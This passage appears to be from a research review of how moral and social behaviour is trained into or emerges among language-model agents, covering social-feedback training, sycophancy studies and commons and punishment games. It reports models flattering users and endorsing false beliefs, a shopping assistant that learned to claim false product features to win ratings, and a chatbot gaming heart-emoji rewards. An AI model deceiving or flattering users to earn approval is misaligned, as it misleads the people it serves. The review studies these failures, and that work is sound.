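A fall in harmful actions does not by itself show that an agent has acquired a value. *Aligning Machiavellian Agents* (2025) trained agents purely to score well in MACHIAVELLI, a set of 134 text games with thousands of labelled ethical decisions. It then steered their choices during play, using separate programs that classified each available action. The agents could behave better without moral training, but would presumably return to their earlier behaviour once the steering stopped. In *Pedagogical Games*, training produced the change, so the agent kept it without steering.

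### Which distances trained behaviour has crossed

Trained moral behaviour has carried over convincingly when only the payoffs of a familiar game change. It has carried over less reliably to new games and unseen dilemmas, where some preferences persist and others disappear or even reverse. One positive result shows transfer from numerical games to unrelated environments, but it holds only for certain games and well-matched models.

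New situations can also differ from training because other people put pressure on the agent. Singh (2026), in *Does Moral Reasoning Training Help or Hurt?*, found that moral training made agents steadier under hostile instructions, though not immune to them, but lowered the largest model's score on an ethics test by about 11 percentage points.

Trained moral behaviour may also have to survive later training, since companies routinely train a model in several stages. The closest evidence comes from *Helpfulness Hurts* (2026), which trained compassion for animals into a model at an intermediate stage and then trained it further. Training for general helpfulness lowered scores on an English test of moral reasoning by 25.5 percentage points, although it made the models more likely to acknowledge uncertainty. Models further trained on computer code kept more of their compassion for animals than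 those trained for helpfulness, in every language tested. None of the studies of moral rewards or *Homo moralis* ran an equivalent test.

Their results also don't show how an agent behaves when it has reason to think nobody is checking, or in work that lasts for weeks and affects real people. The formula in Lu and colleagues' pricing test left out the customers who paid the prices. In most real decisions, the agent would first have to notice that someone outside the interaction stands to lose.

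## Training models on social feedback

Designers can reward a model using a moral formula based on what they value. They can also use others' reactions as the reward, and training then adjusts the model's weights towards behaviour that gets good reactions. Researchers have tried this with simulated neighbours and with the users of real chatbots.

### A simulated society

Liu, Yang and colleagues objected in *Training Socially Aligned Language Models in Simulated Human Society* (2024, first posted in 2023) that language models learn in isolation, while people learn norms by acting, hearing what others think and adjusting. They built simulated societies of 100 agents on a ten-by-ten grid. Every agent was a copy of an existing language model, GPT-4 in one society and older OpenAI models in two others.

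An exchange begins when an agent receives a contentious question, one of 9,662 from a dataset published by Anthropic. The agent looks up its past answers to similar questions, which helps keep its opinions consistent, and writes a draft. Nearby agents rate the draft and explain their ratings, and the agent revises it. Observer agents, which have no memory, score the answers on how well they fit accepted social values and how engaging they are. The simulation ends when the product of the two scores stops rising.

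The researchers turned the records into about 169,000 training examples for Alpaca, a small open model with 7 billion weights. In the first of three stages, imitation, Alpaca saw several answers to the same question and learned to favour the one with the highest rating. Next it learned to write the kind of comments that the neighbours had made. In the last stage, realignment, it received a question with a bad answer attached and learned to criticise the answer and write a better one. For imitation and realignment, training tries to make this quantity as small as possible:

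$$J = J_{\text{best}} + 0.2\sum_{i}\max\big(J_{\text{best}} - J_i + (r_{\text{best}} - r_i)M,\;0\big)$$

Here $r_i$ is the rating of answer $i$, $M$ is a constant, and $J_i$ increases as the model becomes less likely to write that answer. If the best answer is rated 7 and another is rated 3, the formula adds a penalty until the worse answer's $J$ exceeds the best one's by $4M$. For an answer rated 6, the required gap is only $M$. The model therefore learns to avoid much worse answers more strongly than slightly worse ones.

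Human raters then scored the results from 1 to 10. In the harder test, each question came with a harmful answer attached to try to mislead the model.

| Model | Ordinary questions | Harmful answer attached |
|---|---|---|
| Alpaca before this training | 5.49 | 2.52 |
| Alpaca trained only to copy good answers | 6.31 | 3.49 |
| Alpaca without the realignment stage | 6.56 | 6.59 |
| Alpaca with all three stages | 7.35 | 8.23 |
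| ChatGPT at the time | 7.72 | 8.43 |

For a model of that size and period, this was a large improvement. But the harder test had the same format as the realignment stage, a question followed by a bad answer, so some of the gain may come from practice with that format.

The society also probably passed on values that its models already had instead of creating norms of its own. The observers were copies of ChatGPT, which OpenAI had already trained on human ratings, and the designers had given the agents a rule that encouraged them to improve their answers. The interaction still seems to have added something, because training Alpaca on the resulting data worked better than training it on data from agents without memories. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that such a society may mostly reflect mainstream opinion, and that it treats norms as fixed.

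### Rewards for each remark

Later work has concentrated on Sotopia, an environment in which two agents with private goals hold a conversation. In *SOTOPIA-π*, Wang, Yu and colleagues trained a small model on conversations that a language model had rated highly. The small model became about as good at reaching its goals as an agent based on GPT-4.

A rating for a whole conversation doesn't show which remarks helped. In *Sotopia-RL*, Yu, Qi and colleagues (2025) had GPT-4o read each finished conversation and score every remark from 0 to 1 for its contribution. They multiplied each remark's score by the conversation's score, so a remark scored 0.5 in a conversation scored 8 gets 4. They did this separately for reaching the goal, maintaining the relationship and gaining knowledge, then put the three results on a common scale and averaged them. They trained a reward model to predict this average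 from the conversation so far, and used its predictions to train a 7-billion-weight model.

On Sotopia's hardest scenarios, with GPT-4o as the partner, the trained model scored 7.17 for reaching its goals, compared with 6.97 for GPT-4o itself. Adding the relationship and knowledge rewards to the goal reward raised the model's rating from 7.21 to 7.81 when GPT-4o was the judge, but only from 5.80 to 5.89 when humans were. GPT-4o had also supplied the training labels, so much of the gain in its ratings may come from the model learning to produce what GPT-4o rates highly. Yu and colleagues argue against this because the model also improved according to other language models, but those may rate the same things highly.

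The training also rewards social skill more than good conduct. Yu and colleagues observe that a misleading claim can win a negotiation. Sotopia has scores for following social rules and keeping secrets, but the final reward omitted them.

Ratings also discard the reasons behind them. *Reinforcing Human Behavior Simulation via Verbal Feedback* (Sun, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) starts from the way a child learns from a parent who says "that was rude". The model makes an attempt, receives a comment in words and writes an improved version. Training uses both versions so that the model later needs no comment. The trained model scored 36% higher on average than the original across ten tasks, and beat GPT-5.4 on six. However, the tasks reward realistic imitation of people, such as fictional characters or struggling students, which sometimes means being rude.

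### When users supply the approval

Meta could collect far more reactions from the users of its chatbot. In *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, Han, Chen and colleagues (2025) trained a reward model to predict whether an answer would get a heart emoji, which users gave to about 0.1% of messages. They then trained a language model with rewards for helpfulness (weight 0.7), safety (0.3) and predicted hearts (0.1 in one version and 0.3 in another).

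In a live test, the lower weight increased the rate of hearts by 9.7% and the higher weight by 28%. The model's tone became more bubbly, while its scores for helpfulness and safety fell. When the researchers pushed the training too far, the model kept ending its messages with "Bye! Sending Love!". Users often give a heart as they leave a conversation, so a warm goodbye was an easy way to earn one. The reward model also sometimes gave lower scores to justified refusals, because users rarely like being refused.

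A similar signal contributed to a failure at OpenAI. On 24 and 25 April 2025, the company rolled out an update to GPT-4o in ChatGPT. The new version flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. This is sycophancy, the tendency to agree with or flatter a user when the situation calls for something else.

According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the update included a new reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, as well as changes involving memory and newer data. Each change had looked beneficial by itself, but the company believes that together they weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

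Before the release, a small number of users tried the update and seemed to like it. Some expert testers said the model felt slightly off, but OpenAI had no specific test for sycophancy yet and released the update based on the users' response. On 27 April, OpenAI changed the model's system prompt to limit the damage, and it began withdrawing the update the next day.

Several things changed at once, so the episode doesn't show how much the thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings contributed. But OpenAI used approval both to train the model and to help decide whether to release it. This weakened the checks, because a bias in users' ratings could affect training and then go undetected before release.

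### How sycophantic current models are

The problem continued after that update. *AI Sycophancy and Decisions* (2026) tested 102 models from 17 companies, including those behind the leading chatbots in September 2026. It reports that every model gave more considerations for the user's leaning than against it, though newer models were no worse than older ones. Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, found that 11 models affirmed users' actions 49% more often than people did, even when the actions involved deception or breaking the law. In their experiments, a single conversation with a sycophantic model made people less willing to take responsibility in a conflict.

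Agreement is often the right response, though, and a good measurement has to allow for that. In *From Preference Data to Personalization*, Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026) used 3,298 messages, each containing a claim labeled as, for example, false or open to dispute. They counted only unwarranted agreement, and the rate ranged from 0.18% to 47.88% across 14 models. All the models had presumably received some training on people's preferences, so such training doesn't have to produce a model that agrees with everything.

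Bhattacharjee and colleagues also looked for the cause in three datasets of human preferences. In each, they compared how often raters chose the more agreeable of two answers with how often they chose the less agreeable one. The rates differed by only 10.6, 8.6 and 1.5 percentage points, and agreement was often appropriate. They conclude that these results weaken the simple explanation that people teach models to flatter them.

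A weak preference can still have a strong effect. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, start from a standard result about what training on human feedback produces if it works perfectly:

$$p_{\text{new}}(y) \propto p_{\text{original}}(y)\, e^{k\,r(y)}$$

Here $p(y)$ is the probability of answer $y$, $r(y)$ is its reward, and $k$ measures how strongly training pushes the model towards high-reward answers. Suppose a user states a false belief, and the original model agrees with it 20% of the time. Raters choose the agreeing answer over the correction in 60% of comparisons, or odds of 1.5 to 1. If all agreeing answers earn one reward and all corrections another, each unit of $k$ multiplies the model's odds of agreeing by 1.5. The model agrees 27% of the time at $k = 1$ and 65% of the time at $k = 5$.

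If raters prefer the correction, the same process makes the model less sycophantic. To see which case is more common, Shapira and colleagues took factual questions in which the user suggests a wrong answer and had public reward models score 64 agreeing and 64 correcting answers to each. The agreeing answers scored higher on average for about 30–40% of the questions. When the researchers picked the highest-scoring of several answers, sycophancy rose on those questions and fell on the rest. Training on such scores therefore makes errors more common on the questions where agreement scores higher, even though correction scored higher on most questions in this test.

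### Whose approval, and when

Defenders of social feedback can reply that these systems collected feedback from the wrong people, or collected it too early. The three preference collections partly support the first objection. The table shows, in percentage points, how much more often raters chose the more agreeable answer than the less agreeable one.

| Collection | Raters | All claims | False moral or interpersonal claims |
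|---|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF | Crowdworkers who imagine they wrote the request | 10.6 | 3.4 |
| Chatbot Arena | Users of a public website | 8.6 | 23.4 |
| Community Alignment | Annotators in five countries | 1.5 | −2.3 |

Chatbot Arena's users compare answers to their own questions, and they strongly favoured agreement when their moral claims were false. Shapira and colleagues had predicted that sycophancy would be worse when the person asking the question also rates the answers, because people who hold a false belief tend to prefer answers that agree with it. The figures only partly fit this prediction, since HH-RLHF has the largest difference overall. The datasets also contain different questions, so who rates the answers may not explain the whole contrast.

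*Via Negativa for AI Alignment* (2026) argues the opposite, that no amount of preference data can solve the problem. According to the paper, when raters only choose the better of two responses, their choices can't fully separate a better answer from a more agreeable one. The figures for Community Alignment count against the strongest version of this claim, because its raters slightly preferred less agreement with false moral claims. But the difference was only 2.3 points, and Bhattacharjee and colleagues did not train a model on any of the three collections to see what it would learn.

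Replacing the human raters with a language model doesn't necessarily help, because marking criteria written for a kind-sounding value can end up rewarding agreement. Bhattacharjee and colleagues asked Claude Opus to write criteria for values such as supportiveness and social harmony. The criteria for supportiveness rewarded answers that "validate their views", although the request had not mentioned agreement. The researchers then trained a small model on 20 such sets of criteria, one at a time. It agreed inappropriately in 39.9% of cases on average, compared with 36.9% for criteria that favoured the opposite values. They had picked values likely to cause problems, and values chosen at random had mixed effects.

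The evidence about timing is stronger. *RLHS* (Liang, Hu et al., 2025) trained a shopping assistant that knew the products' features, while its simulated customers had to ask about them. A customer's utility was 0 for buying nothing and −1 for buying an unsuitable product. For a suitable product, it was the lowest price of any suitable product divided by the price paid, so a customer who paid 50% more than the lowest price got about 0.67.

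When the customers rated the conversation immediately, their satisfaction rose during training while their utility fell below zero. The assistant had learned to claim, for example, that a television had 8K resolution when it didn't. Liang and colleagues then simulated what happened after each purchase and showed the customer the outcome before asking for a rating. Utility rose along with satisfaction, and the assistant admitted when no product met the requirement. It also became more truthful on a general test, although it had trained only on shopping. Language models played the customers during training, but in a study with real people, participants were also better off and more satisfied with the assistant trained on ratings given after the outcome.

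*Sotopia-RL* reports a similar result. The trained model scored 7.81 on achieving its goals when GPT-4o rated each remark after the conversation ended, compared with 6.69 when GPT-4o rated each remark during it.

Waiting before asking for a rating helps only if the rater discovers the harm in the meantime. A customer will notice that a television has the wrong resolution, but someone who was told they were right in a quarrel may lose a friend and never blame the advice, and the friend doesn't get to rate it. *Social sycophancy differs across access modes of large language models* (2026) uses a test that detects this problem. The test presents a model with the same conflict from each side, and counts the model as morally sycophantic if it tells both people that they are not at fault. A model that judged the conflict consistently would give both the same verdict. Training could similarly ask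 both people to rate the advice, though each might still prefer to hear that the other was wrong.

### Joining fixed and learned rewards

The roadmap by Tennant and colleagues combines a fixed moral formula with a reward model learned from people's preferences, so people's approval would be one source of values rather than the only one. The formula also costs less than ratings because a program can compute it without human raters.

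The roadmap is a position paper, so the evidence must come from elsewhere. Shapira and colleagues offer a small example of such a combination, although they don't present it in those terms. They keep the learned reward and subtract a fixed penalty when the model agrees with a false belief. In the example with the 60% preference, a penalty of about 0.41 cancels the advantage of agreeing, and the model still agrees 20% of the time, as it did before training. They prove that this is the smallest change that stops training from increasing sycophancy. But the training program must recognise both the false belief and the agreement, and a model could learn to agree in ways the program misses, for example by choosing its facts selectively.

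The balance between the two parts also matters. Meta's training already combined hearts with rewards for helpfulness and safety, and OpenAI already had a signal that restrained sycophancy. In both cases, the models did worse on the other goals when users' approval gained influence. Adapting to the user can also increase inappropriate agreement. Bhattacharjee and colleagues found that placing a short profile of the user before the question raised it by about 7 percentage points, without any change to the weights. A reward model that learned each user's moral preferences might have a similar effect.

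It is also unclear how long values learned from social feedback would last once the feedback stopped. *Alignment by Socialization* (2026) proposes testing this by training a language model on human feedback and then rewarding it only for completing tasks. A second model would get the same training in reverse order, to measure how much human feedback it takes to undo what the model learned from the tasks.

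## Cooperation and punishment in simulated groups

Training on social feedback changes a model's weights. Other researchers keep the weights fixed, give several copies of a model a shared resource, and observe whether the group develops and enforces rules. Because the weights are fixed, the agents can learn from one another only through text in their prompts.

### A lake that doubles every month

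*Cooperate or Collapse* (Piatti, Jin and colleagues, 2024) introduced GovSim, an influential early simulation in which five copies of a language model share a lake that holds at most 100 tons of fish. Each month the agents choose their catches in private, see what everyone took, and talk. The remaining fish then double, up to the 100-ton limit. If each agent takes 10 tons, the 50 tons left grow back to 100. If each takes 12, the 40 tons left grow to only 80, and the same catch the next month leaves 20.

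Most models of the time ruined the shared resource (a lake, pasture or river) within a month or two. GPT-4o did best, keeping it alive for all 12 months in 53% of runs. Conversation helped, and without it the better models overused the resource by 22%. Adding a greedy newcomer cut GPT-4o's success rate to 33%, though in some runs the other agents persuaded the newcomer to take less.

The researchers also tried an old test from moral philosophy, which is to ask what would happen if everyone did the same. They added a sentence to each agent's memory warning that the resource would shrink next month if everyone took more than a certain amount. Groups then lasted four months longer on average. But that amount was the sustainable limit, which the agents would otherwise have had to calculate, so the improvement may have come from the moral idea, from being given the limit, or from both.

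### Fishing without knowing the payoffs

An agent that knows the fish double each month can calculate the right catch without learning from its neighbours, or recall a similar puzzle from its training data. In *The Role of Social Learning and Collective Norm Formation in Fostering Cooperation*, Gupta, Zhong and colleagues (2026) therefore withheld the equations. Their ten villagers know how much they must eat each day and that they die if their savings fall below zero. They can see one another's fishing effort and savings, but must learn from experience how much fish their effort yields and how fast the fish grow back.

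Villager $i$ chooses an effort $e_i$ between 0 and 1. With $R$ fish in the lake, its catch $h_i$ and the number left after everyone has fished, $R^{+}$, are

$$h_i = \alpha\, e_i R, \qquad R^{+} = \max\Big(0,\; R - \sum_i h_i\Big)$$

and the next round begins with

$$R_{\text{next}} = R^{+} + r\,R^{+}\left(1 - \frac{R^{+}}{K}\right)$$

Here $\alpha$ is how efficient fishing is, $K$ is the most fish the lake can hold, and $r$ is the growth rate. The longer 2025 version of the paper sets $K$ at 300, and $r$ at 0.6 for a rich lake or 0.2 for a harsh one.

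Suppose $\alpha$ is 0.04 and all ten villagers fish a full lake at half effort. Each catches 0.04 × 0.5 × 300 = 6 fish, which leaves 240. In the rich lake, 0.6 × 240 × (1 − 240/300) = 28.8 fish grow back, so the next round starts with 268.8. In the harsh lake, only 9.6 grow back. If the villagers keep fishing at half effort, the rich lake settles at about 219 fish, while the harsh lake slowly empties. The villagers don't know which lake they have, so they don't know whether half effort is sustainable.

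After fishing, each villager can pick one other to punish, which removes 10 from the target's savings. A villager who catches 6 fish and eats 3 each round would lose more than three rounds' gains. The parameter list sets the punisher's loss at 0. If the language-model groups also used that value, villagers could enforce rules without the sacrifice that makes enforcement hard among people. Finally, each villager revises its personal strategy, proposes a community policy in a sentence or so, and votes. The winning policy goes word for word into everyone's prompt for the next round.

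Each villager started with a short personal strategy, either altruistic ("Preserve the lake for future generations") or selfish ("Take as much as you can before others do"). Gupta and colleagues ran all-altruistic, all-selfish and mixed groups, ten times each, for up to 50 rounds. A run ended early if the fish ran out or any villager starved, so a group could also fail by fishing too little.

| Model | Survival in the harsh lake | Survival in the rich lake |
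|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | Longer from an altruistic start | Often close to 50 rounds, especially from a selfish start |
| Claude Sonnet 4 and GPT-4o | Longer from an altruistic start | About 30 rounds from any start |
| Four smaller models | Early collapse from any start | Often longer from a selfish start, because altruists sometimes starved |

Gupta and colleagues also measured efficiency, the group's catch divided by the largest catch the lake could sustain. With these growth rates, that limit is 45 fish a round in the rich lake and 15 in the harsh one. In the harsh lake, the smaller models far exceeded the limit at first and then ran out of fish. In the rich lake, DeepSeek-R1's efficiency settled after 15 to 20 rounds and then rose slowly, while Claude Sonnet 4 and GPT-4o settled at a lower level and stayed there.

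The proposed policies help explain the difference. DeepSeek-R1's villagers began by proposing that everyone fish at full effort, mistakenly believing this would keep the lake full. They soon changed the target, and after round 40 they cautiously raised it. GPT-4o's villagers kept theirs almost the same throughout. DeepSeek-R1's policy seems to have changed with the group's experience, while GPT-4o's looks more like a default the model started with. In the rich lake, the choice of model accounted for 28% of the variation in survival, while the starting strategies accounted for only 2%.

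### What kept the groups going

Gupta and colleagues tested which parts of the simulation mattered by removing the vote, the villagers' view of their peers' results, or both, for three of the models. Groups with neither lasted 16.2 rounds on average. Groups with only peer learning lasted 17.6, and groups with only the vote lasted 27.1. The average of 21.0 across all four versions implies that groups with both lasted about 23 rounds, so adding peer learning to the vote seems to have made groups fail slightly sooner.

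In any one round, the villager who fishes hardest catches the most, so someone who copies the most successful neighbour will often copy an overfisher. Imitation favours restraint only if punishment takes away what the overfisher gained, or if people compare results over a long enough time to see the damage from overfishing.

Willis, Zhao and colleagues (2026) found the same problem on a larger scale in *Evaluating Collective Behaviour of Hundreds of LLM Agents*. They had three models write strategies for social dilemmas, with instructions either to be selfish or to serve the group. They then simulated 512 users who tended to switch to whatever model and attitude earned their peers more. When the users played in larger groups, selfish strategies took over and total payoffs were low.

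The vote worked better, but it makes the villagers' obedience harder to interpret. Each villager's prompt includes the winning policy under the label "Shared community policy", and language models are heavily trained to follow instructions in their prompts. The villagers may therefore be following the policy as they would any other instruction, even though other copies of the model wrote it.

It is unclear from the study whether punishment helped the language-model agents. When Gupta and colleagues disabled punishment in round 15 among simple rule-following agents, the agents' fish ran out faster. In their tests of the language-model villages, they removed the vote and the agents' view of their peers but kept punishment in place.

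### Groups that can punish

Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues let agents choose whether to play under sanctions. Seven copies of a model played a public goods game for 15 rounds, and at the start of each round every agent joined one of two groups. Members of the sanctioning group could spend tokens to reward or punish one another, and members of the other group could not. In the human experiment that inspired the design, people were wary of the sanctioning group at first, but nearly all had moved there by the end.

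| Player | Joined the sanctioning group | Average contribution out of 20 | Punishments per reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 93% (final rounds) | 18.3 | 1.66 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 99.6% | 18.7 | 0.06 |
| GPT-4o | 97.5% | 13.7 | 0.00 |
| o3-mini, medium effort | 100% | 11.1 | 0.71 |
| o3-mini, low effort | 43% | 9.3 | 0.22 |
| o1-mini | 28% | 5.4 | 0.60 |

The last three rows show early reasoning models, which OpenAI trained to work through a problem at length before answering. Most of the reasoning models often opted out of the sanctioning group, and o1-mini's agents gave five tokens or fewer 69% of the time. One of these agents explained that contributing nothing would maximise its own payoff. But o3-mini at medium effort always joined the group and still contributed only about half its tokens, so opting out can't fully explain the low contributions.

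People punished more often than they rewarded, but every model, including those that cooperated well, rewarded more often than it punished. In this game a reward costs one token and gives the recipient one, so members who all reward one another equally end up where they started. A punishment removes three tokens for each one spent, which gives free-riders a reason to contribute. Llama's groups contributed nearly everything with hardly any punishment, which suggests that its agents were already willing to contribute. That willingness may also have led them to choose the sanctioning group, in which case the sanctions had little effect.

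*LLM Agents as Static Level-k Players in Behavioural Games* (Teo, 2026) directly compares the same game with and without punishment, using six sizes of Qwen 2.5, an older family of open models. Four players received 20 tokens a round for ten rounds, and each token put in the pot paid 0.4 tokens to every player. In published experiments with people, the chance to punish raised the average contribution in the last round from 3.0 tokens to 15.2. Among Qwen agents, it lowered the contribution at every size, by 0.25 to 2.32 tokens.

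Part of the explanation is that punishment prevents a decline in people's contributions that did not occur among the agents. Without punishment, people's contributions fell by nearly a token a round, while the agents' stayed level or rose. But the largest model gave only 8 tokens in the last round without punishment, so it had plenty of room to give more, and with punishment it gave 7.5.

The agents also punished the wrong players, with higher contributors receiving more punishment at three of the six model sizes. Some people also punish high contributors, often in revenge, and where this is common, punishment works less well among people too. Revenge doesn't explain the agents' behaviour, since being punished in one round had almost no connection with punishing in the next. Only the largest model clearly targeted low contributors. These patterns changed with the wording of the prompt, and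 the program recorded any answer it couldn't read as no punishment, so Teo treats them as provisional.

If punishment falls on generous players, contributing less is a reasonable response. The experiment therefore doesn't show that agents ignore punishment aimed at free-riders. To test whether they do, a researcher could replace the punishers with a program that always fines free-riders and see whether the agents start to contribute.

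Teo's own explanation draws on level-k theory, which ranks players by how many steps ahead they reason. A level-0 player doesn't think strategically, and a player at each higher level chooses the best reply to players one level below. Teo argues that a Qwen agent recognises the type of game, adopts the level that training has linked to it, and keeps to that level. For example, the largest model contributed 1.8 to 3.3 tokens more when the game had no fixed end, in line with theory, but it hardly ever cut its contribution when told it was the final round. Its behaviour was not entirely static, though. When Teo told it what the others would give, it raised its own contribution by about half a token or more for each extra token, much as people do. Teo also notes that more capable models in another study did defect in the last round, so this explanation may not apply to them.

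### Paying to prevent a disaster that can't happen

Newer models show a similar rigidity in a different game. In *Cooperation Without Adaptation*, Huynh, Pham and colleagues (2026) gave six players 40 units each. In each of ten rounds, each player puts 0, 2 or 4 units into a pool. If the pool reaches 120, everyone keeps what they have left. If it falls short, a disaster wipes out all the savings with probability $p$.

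If each player contributes a fair share of the target, 20 units, each keeps 20. If nobody contributes, each player keeps 40 units with probability $1-p$, or $40(1-p)$ on average. At a 90% risk that average is only 4 units, so the group does better on average by contributing. At a 10% risk it is 36, so the group does better on average by contributing nothing. The two options are equal at a 50% risk. In an earlier experiment with the same rules, people reached the target in half of their games at 90% risk and in none at 10%.

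Four of the five models contributed about the fair share at every risk above zero. A very cautious player might do that, because the disaster leaves it with nothing. But caution can't explain contributions at zero risk, when the pool protects nobody and the contributed units are lost. The table gives the average total contribution per player in groups of identical models, including versions whose prompt said that only the player's own final payoff mattered.

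| Model | No risk | No risk, neutral wording | No risk, own payoff only | 10% risk, own payoff only | 90% risk, own payoff only |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 20.9 | 18.0 | 0.3 | 19.8 | 20.2 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 20.0 | 19.9 | 1.4 | 20.2 | 20.0 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 0.0 | 0.4 | 0.2 | 7.7 | 20.1 |
| Qwen3-235B | 18.0 | 18.1 | 4.8 | 6.4 | 10.1 |
| Grok 4.20 | 37.4 | 39.8 | 36.7 | 36.7 | 38.7 |

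The original prompt gave the player no goal but described the target as something the group "must" reach, so an agent could reasonably have taken reaching it as its task. Yet four models kept contributing after the researchers replaced that language with neutral wording, and three of those four stopped or nearly stopped once they had a stated goal. They seem to have defaulted to contributing an equal share when the situation was unclear. Given the goal, only GPT-5.6 Luna went from a small contribution at low risk to the fair share at high risk.

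When asked separately, Claude, Gemini and GPT-5.6 Luna mostly identified which option paid more at each level of risk, but they still contributed the same amount. Ignorance of the odds therefore doesn't fully explain this behavior.

An exact equal split is also fragile. Six Gemini agents always reached the target, but when a Qwen agent replaced one of them, the group succeeded in only 11 of 30 games, because Qwen usually contributed nothing in the last round and no agent had contributed extra to cover the gap. A group that looks cooperative when all its members are the same model may be unable to cope when one member is a different model.

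### What a moral story changes

In *When Ethics and Payoffs Diverge*, Backmann, Piedrahita and colleagues (2025) tested nine models on two-player versions of the Prisoner's Dilemma and the public goods game, first in neutral terms and then in stories where defecting meant doing something wrong. Defecting could mean cheating a business partner by hiding earnings, training a product on data that violates users' privacy, or selling a cleaning product that harms the environment. In most of the games, the other player was a simple program that always cooperated or always defected.

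Every model cooperated more in the stories. GPT-4o's cooperation rate rose from 20% to 68%, Claude 3.7 Sonnet's from 34% to 56%, and DeepSeek-R1's from 1% to 15%. But none behaved well throughout, and all of them cooperated less when a low payoff could end the game for them.

Most models cooperated most in the story about a business partner and least in the privacy story, where the victims were users who weren't playing. It is reasonable to behave differently in different stories, since violating people's privacy does more harm than keeping a token. But if the models were weighing harm, the stories with outside victims should have had at least as much effect as the one about a business partner. Backmann and colleagues suggest that the relationship between the players explains the difference, since the business partners had signed a contract and the players in the other two stories were competitors.

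The stories raised cooperation even though the agents had no group to learn from. Much of the cooperation came from the opening description, so an experimenter who ran only the version with the contract might have wrongly concluded that two agents had built up trust over several rounds.

### Telling a habit from a group's history

Earlier training may lead language models to show restraint at a shared lake in the first round, before the group has any history. Copies of one model are also likely to agree without influencing one another, because they give similar answers to similar prompts. In Gupta and colleagues' villages, models from the same company tended to end with similar patterns of agreement, and whether the villagers had started out selfish or altruistic mattered much less. One would expect this if much of the agreement came from training.

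One way to separate the two is to change the payoffs while keeping the story the same. The zero-risk game does this, as do the rich and harsh lakes, where an agent with a fixed idea of moderate fishing will fish the wrong amount in one of the lakes. Huynh and colleagues also looked at contributions after the pool had reached its target or could no longer reach it. Claude, Gemini and GPT-5.6 Luna almost stopped contributing at that point, while Qwen and Grok continued. Since the prompt didn't show the running total, some of those wasted contributions may have come from adding it up incorrectly.

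Another control replaces the other players with programs that follow fixed rules. For every model except Grok, the type of partner explained 69% to 92% of the variation in contributions, while the level of risk, alone or combined with the type of partner, explained at most 5%. So these agents respond to their partners, even though they seldom choose the response with the highest payoff. Qwen, for instance, contributed more when its partners contributed nothing.

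Researchers can also block the ways agents influence one another. Gupta and colleagues' villages lasted about 16 rounds when agents could neither vote nor see their peers, compared with about 23 rounds when they could do both. These forms of social contact can explain only the difference of about seven rounds.

A stricter test would let two groups of the same model settle on different rules, then have new agents read the record of one group or the other before joining in. The rules should be arbitrary, such as fishing only in even-numbered rounds. If newcomers follow whichever rule they read about, they must have learned it from the group, because nothing in their training would favour even rounds over odd ones.

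## How behaviour spreads between agents and whether it lasts

If a group of agents settles on one letter out of ten, the agents have probably influenced one another, because the choice of letter is about as arbitrary as a rule to fish only in even-numbered rounds.

### Agreeing on a letter

Flint Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli (2024), in *Emergent Social Conventions and Collective Bias in LLM Populations*, studied groups of 24 copies of a language model. A program repeatedly picked two agents at random, and each chose a letter from a list of ten. Both gained 100 points if the letters matched and lost 50 if they didn't. Each agent's prompt reported its last five meetings but didn't mention a wider group, so an agent had no reason to seek agreement with anyone except its current partner.

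The groups still reached agreement, and with three of the four models a single letter had become dominant by about the 15th round. Groups of up to 200 agents also reached agreement. In a simpler version with only the letters Q and M, agents nearly always kept their letter after a match and switched after a mismatch.

This copying should favour neither letter, and at the first meeting Llama 3.1 agents chose the two about equally often. By the third meeting they leaned towards M. An agent that had played M and met Q, then played Q and met M, went back to M 85% of the time. With the letters swapped, it went back to Q only 45% of the time. Small differences like this built up until groups usually settled on M. A later paper, *Group size effects and collective misalignment in LLM multi-agent systems* (Flint, Aiello and colleagues, 2025), found that groups could reverse an individual preference.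 Single Llama agents leaned towards the word "straight" over "gay", but groups of six or more favoured "gay". Larger groups also settled on the same word more predictably.

Once a group had settled on one letter, Flint Ashery and colleagues added agents that always used the other. In experiments with people, a committed minority of about 25% has been enough to overturn a convention. Among the language models, the share needed ranged from 2% (one agent in 48) in a Llama 3 group to 67% in a Llama 2 group. Llama 3.1 groups that started on the weaker letter abandoned it without any committed agents.

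Barrie and Törnberg (*Emergent LLM behaviors are observationally equivalent to data leakage*, 2025) object that the agents may only be reproducing what their training data contained about such games. They gave 14 models the rules, and most identified a coordination game and the benefit of repeating a successful choice. Flint Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli (*Reply to "Emergent LLM behaviors are observationally equivalent to data leakage"*, 2025) answer that the models treated the game as one with a single partner. If every pair had stuck to its first match, the group would have split between several letters.

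The reply is convincing on the main point. Agents may try to match because they have read about coordination games, but that would not explain why they give up an established letter when a few others keep choosing a different one. Still, the convention they learned required no sacrifice to follow. It also existed only in their records of recent meetings, so an agent that lost its record would choose as it had at the start.

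### Following a role model

In *How do Role Models Shape Collective Morality?*, Liao, Tang and colleagues (2026) tested whether a role model could spread good behaviour. Seven followers, all running on GPT-4o, lived for 30 simulated days in a valley where food was scarce. Each day, every follower made a plan, took one action, read a summary of the others' actions, rated the role model and reflected. Followers could gather or share food, form an alliance, rest, overexploit resources or rob someone. The role model, Elder Yuri, consistently cooperated and began with 396 health points, compared with 24 for each follower. The researchers ran the simulation three times.

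Each follower kept a set of numbers for how much it valued four kinds of action, and Liao and colleagues combined them into a score:

$$S = (V_{\text{ally}} + V_{\text{share}}) - (V_{\text{exploit}} + V_{\text{rob}})$$

Each value lies between −1 and 1, so the score lies between −4 and 4. Followers started with 0.4 for alliances, 0.3 for sharing and 0.7 for each harmful act, for a score of −0.7. Yuri's score was 3.6.

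Exploitation and robbery fell by about 65% between the first five days and the last few. The followers' scores rose, including those of followers described in their prompts as purely selfish. Liao and colleagues then changed one feature at a time to find out why.

| Version | Prosocial followers, days 1–5 | Prosocial followers, days 26–30 | Selfish followers, days 1–5 | Selfish followers, days 26–30 |
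|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yuri cooperates and succeeds | 0.26 | 0.90 | −0.16 | 0.88 |
| Yuri's cooperation fails | −0.62 | 0.73 | −0.65 | −0.60 |
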